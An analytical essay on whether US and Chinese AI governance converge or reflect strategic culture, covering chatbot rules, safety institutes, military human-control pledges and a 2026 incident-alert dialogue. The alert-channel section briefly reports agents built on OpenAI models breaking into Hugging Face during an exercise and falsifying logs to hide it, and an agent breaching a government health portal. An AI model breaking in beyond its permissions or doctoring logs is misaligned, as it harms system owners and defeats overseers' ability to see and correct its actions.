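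However, California had passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. It requires a reminder to take a break at least every three hours when the operator knows that the user is a minor. The draft rules that Chinese regulators published that December would have required one after two hours for all users. An American state and a one-party government chose nearly the same remedy for the same product. Chinese officials may have borrowed the idea from California, but they had little need to, because they had already been limiting how long children could play online games. The rules on human-like AI are therefore evidence for convergence as well as for a Chinese habit of supervising what people do online.

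### Who controls the companies

Since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that Trump described it as a way for the companies to "self-police".

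The culture argument predicts this difference, but American policy has changed too much to be purely a matter of culture. On 20 November 2026 Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. Within about three years the government had imposed a reporting duty, dropped it, accepted promises instead and begun to talk of rules shared with China. That is much faster than Gray thought people could reshape a culture. His defenders could reply that Biden asked companies for reports but never made them seek permission, so the American habit of not requiring permission has survived every change of policy. That seems right, but this habit is narrower than the usual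 contrast between a free market and a controlling state implies.

Gilad Abiri (2026) argued in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that Washington and Beijing should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Their practices differ most on this point. If both governments wanted pre-release tests, Chinese officials could add them to an existing procedure, while American officials would need new legislation or the companies' consent.

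American companies have gone further than Chinese ones in testing for catastrophic risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reviews research showing that American developers defined "dangerous capabilities" and tested for them, while Chinese developers acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. The main exception is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose evaluations use methods shared with American and British ones. Chinese companies face more official control than American ones but test less for catastrophic risks, which suggests that Beijing built its controls mainly for other purposes.

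China's AI safety institute is a more likely case of emulation. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. Chinese researchers and officials launched a counterpart in February 2025, four months before the American government removed the word "safety" from its own institute's name. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in a Carnegie Endowment study, note that the Chinese institute faces "substantial domestic challenges" as well as growing geopolitical tension. It is a network of existing institutions whose main role has been to represent China in discussions abroad, whereas the British and American institutes were set up to test models. China thus copied the label more than the function, probably because it wanted to take part in meetings of such institutes.

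The industry explanation has a mixed record. Chinese regulators softened their April 2023 draft rules on generative AI before issuing the final version that July, after companies and academics objected. In the United States, Trump has kept pressing for new data centres despite opposition from voters of both parties in the midterm elections. But ByteDance and Alibaba had to withdraw products in 2026, and Washington has overruled Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, wanted to sell to China, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had sided with him. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department nevertheless tightened the restrictions in November, including on Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries.

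Nvidia's defeat is consistent with the industry explanation, because American AI developers gain when their Chinese competitors cannot buy the best chips. But it shows that companies within the industry have different interests. An analyst who picks the winning company afterwards and calls its interest decisive is arguing in a circle.

### Counting statements in official documents

Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and corporate documents on AI, reading them in their original languages. They took 430 quotations about risks and methods of governance, then graded the overlap between the two countries on each topic as strong, moderate or weak. They found strong or moderate overlap on several topics, including concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems.

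This is useful evidence that the two sides name many of the same problems, but it has limits. The team was looking for common ground to base a dialogue on, which could have made its grading generous, and it published no measure of how consistently independent readers would grade the same passages. The collection also had twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, so an idea had more chances to appear on the Chinese side. It dates from April 2024, so it describes American policy before Trump revoked Biden's order. A similar collection made a year later would probably have shown less overlap, although neither country's strategic culture would have had time to change.

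Other comparisons have the same weakness. Wasil and Durgin compiled statements by leaders in both countries and found that some in each worry about loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. Their compilation doesn't show how many leaders share these worries or whether anyone follows their advice. Similarly, Pipes and Garthoff could each have compiled a volume of Soviet quotations to support his case.

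The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War*, a study of 200 official documents issued between 2016 and July 2024, found that the two national governments were diverging while local governments in the two countries were adopting very similar solutions. A national strategic culture should influence officials in Shenzhen as well as Beijing, so the result counts against a broad version of the culture argument. But Snyder's version concerned only the small group of people who work on security, which does not include mayors. Local officials in both countries also want AI companies to bring jobs and tax revenue, which could explain the similarity without any shared view of danger.

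*China and the U.S. AI Race* (2025), a Duke University thesis subtitled *Convergence by Competition*, also rejects the usual contrast between a Chinese state that directs everything and an American one that leaves companies alone. China gave way to industry in its 2023 rules, and the United States overrode industry with its export controls. Both cases support the thesis's argument, but neither shows that competition caused the convergence.

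### Human control of military decisions

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Neither appears to have given anything up. The United States had made the same commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and nothing public suggests that China had planned otherwise. The Soviet Union may never have put even its semi-automatic Dead Hand system into service. Leaders of quite different states seem reluctant to give this decision to a machine. This favours an explanation based on common constraints over one based on culture, but only slightly, since almost any leader would want to keep control of the decision.

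Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. He told CNBC the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted by AsiaOne). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. The Chinese version is more general. Xinhua, the official news agency, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (reprinted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but for now the evidence that he did is Bessent's account of the conversation.

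It is also unclear what the commitment would require. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could simply approve the whole operation. An officer given ten seconds to accept a machine's list of targets is "involved" but decides very little. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council in Washington, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide and act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations. Whatever the two presidents agreed, each side's wish to act first could leave far less time for human judgement in a conventional battle than Soviet leaders had to decide on a launch under attack.

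Chinese officers have written about this problem for years. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, reported that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human thought to keep up. She found that they had studied American programmes closely, which suggests emulation, but thought the Chinese approach could diverge later because the two militaries have different organisations and strategic cultures. Her work therefore supports the structural convergence argument at first and the strategic culture argument later.

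Procurement is better evidence of what the Chinese military was preparing to do. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University, examines 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment, all published in 2020. The purchases included autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis and predictive maintenance, much like the Pentagon's. Sam Bresnick, also at Georgetown, read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese experts worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders could not trust, as American officers do. But secret contracts may differ from published ones, and the published ones all predate the AI agents of 2026. The journal articles have the same limits as those in the Soviet *Military Thought*.

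The case for a lasting cultural difference rests mainly on how each military commands its forces. Chinese commanders answer to the Party as well as to their superiors, and their system traditionally gives subordinates less freedom than the American one. American officers might therefore use AI to act on their own initiative, while Chinese headquarters might use it to supervise subordinates more closely. This prediction is plausible, and it can be tested because the two militaries' software, training manuals and exercises should differ accordingly. Outsiders have seen too little of any of these to say whether they differ in this way.

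Chinese and American legal formulas on autonomous weapons leave the two governments with similar freedom. In a 2022 paper for talks in Geneva, China described as unacceptable only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve on their own. Few generals would want a weapon with all these traits, so the position restricts China little. The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without fixing a minimum. Both governments have avoided rules that would prevent them from matching the other, as Waltz would have expected.

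### A dialogue with two names

The first formal exchange of the new dialogue took place in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Vice-premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to a Chinese state television report carried by Wallstreetcn. After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, each government announced the dialogue in its own words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would occur "by November". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said "in November". The texts are otherwise almost identical, and in both the governments promise to discuss risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

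The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials kept saying "AI". The difference in name is poor evidence of different strategic cultures, because Trump disliked the usual term and Beijing did not want to adopt his alternative in its official texts.

The two governments disagree more seriously over who should make the rules. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, welcomed the dialogue and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. On 25 November China and the Netherlands declared support for stronger multilateral governance of military AI, as World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* reports. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation".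 Beijing has a practical motive here too, because it can hope for more support from developing countries in the United Nations than in a forum that Washington dominated.

Before the meeting planned for November, Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Taiwan's United Daily News reported that they had agreed to meet on the 27th, and Abiri's article, published on the 24th, described the meeting as due that month. Both accounts were written before the planned date, so neither is evidence that the meeting took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen on the 19th, but that did not replace a meeting of specialists on tests and alerts.

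The alert channel fits the convergence argument best, because it followed an incident that either country could have suffered. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports both this incident and an OpenAI agent's later breach of an Australian government health portal. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, so the incidents cannot be the only reason for the new dialogue.

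Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a working channel would require the United States and China first to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, then to agree on how bad an incident must be before one government warns the other. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

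In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Their threshold was easy to define because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. An equivalent threshold for AI is harder to set, since a misbehaving agent could cause anything from a corrupted file to a national blackout, and nobody may know at first how serious the incident is.

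### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems in both the United States and China. Soviet missile factories could not sell their products to the public or publish their designs, but AI developers can do both with their models. Many Chinese companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that make a trained system work, so Americans can download and run them. Companies on both sides also read each other's research. Emulation is therefore much easier than it was for Soviet engineers, and it can happen without either government choosing it. American and Chinese companies might adopt the same safety tests even while their governments disagree on other matters.

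AI capabilities are also much harder to count than missiles. Satellites cannot photograph what a model can do, and a copy fits on a few disks. Chips are easier to count, but a Chinese company can rent them in another country, which the new American restrictions take into account. Even well-informed Americans describe the gap differently. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, while Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that China was close enough to believe it could catch up. The convergence argument applies once capabilities are similar, so it is hard to test while observers disagree about whether they are.

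The pace of change in AI also makes both arguments hard to test. Nuclear weapons developed slowly enough for analysts to see whether doctrine changed with them, but AI developers release new models every few months. Chinese officials revised their safety framework after a single year, and the November dialogue was only the second exchange under the new arrangement. A belief that has lasted five years is older than most of the AI systems it concerns, but five years is too short to show that the belief is cultural. Convergence theorists can too easily claim that the rules will catch up with capabilities, because the capabilities keep changing.

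The largest difference is that a country's own AI system may be what harms it. Under mutual assured destruction, a government restrained itself because the other side would retaliate. A developer that loses control of an AI agent may damage its own country first, with no enemy involved. A government thinking only of its own people would therefore adopt a safety rule, even without a treaty, if

fall in the probability of disaster × harm at home > cost of delay

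In an example with invented figures, a testing rule cuts the yearly probability of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The disaster would do 5 trillion dollars of damage at home and as much in the rival country. The rule prevents an average of 50 billion dollars of damage a year in the country that adopts it, but the delay costs that country 80 billion a year in lost ground, so a government acting alone rejects it. If the rival runs the same risk and both adopt the rule, each country avoids 100 billion of damage a year, because each is also safer from the other's accidents. The delay also costs less, since neither side falls behind.

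On these figures, two equally capable countries would either both go without the rule or both adopt it by agreement, so their policies would look alike. Similarity alone would not show that they were handling the danger well. If one country were ahead, it might lose less by waiting than the other, and their policies could differ even if officials in both capitals held the same beliefs. Each country would also have to trust that the other was carrying out its tests, which inspectors cannot check by counting launchers.

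Military AI is closer to the nuclear case, because the threat does come from the rival's weapons. Even so, an army that automates faster than it can test may lose control of its own systems in a crisis, and the other side could mistake the accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She told VOA that if either affected nuclear command systems, both countries' leaders should learn of it quickly. They might have to act before anyone knew whether it was an accident or an attack.

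### One pair of countries

The United States and China are only one pair of rivals, and they differ in political system, wealth, access to chips, geography and position in the AI race, any of which could explain a difference between their AI policies. They also watch each other closely, so a similarity could come from copying, from a common danger or from each government's wish not to look less responsible than the other. The American-Soviet comparison has the same weakness, but Cold War historians can compare four decades of nuclear forces and also draw on lectures, tests and interviews. For AI, there are only about three years of government rules, and most of the military evidence is still secret.

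Comparing more countries would help test the two arguments. Britain shares much of its political culture with the United States but is far behind it in building advanced systems. British rules should come to differ from American ones if capability matters more, and stay close if culture does. Changes of government within one country are also informative, because its culture stays nearly the same. Biden and Trump handled AI developers so differently within three years that an analyst should hesitate to explain the present gap with China by national culture alone.

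The next serious accident could provide a clearer test, especially if a Chinese system caused it. The convergence argument implies that Beijing would then make companies test for loss of control and report failures, and that Washington would do the same after its own incidents. If, several years later, Chinese officials still focused on what chatbots say to the public and American officials still relied on companies' promises, the culture argument would have predicted better.
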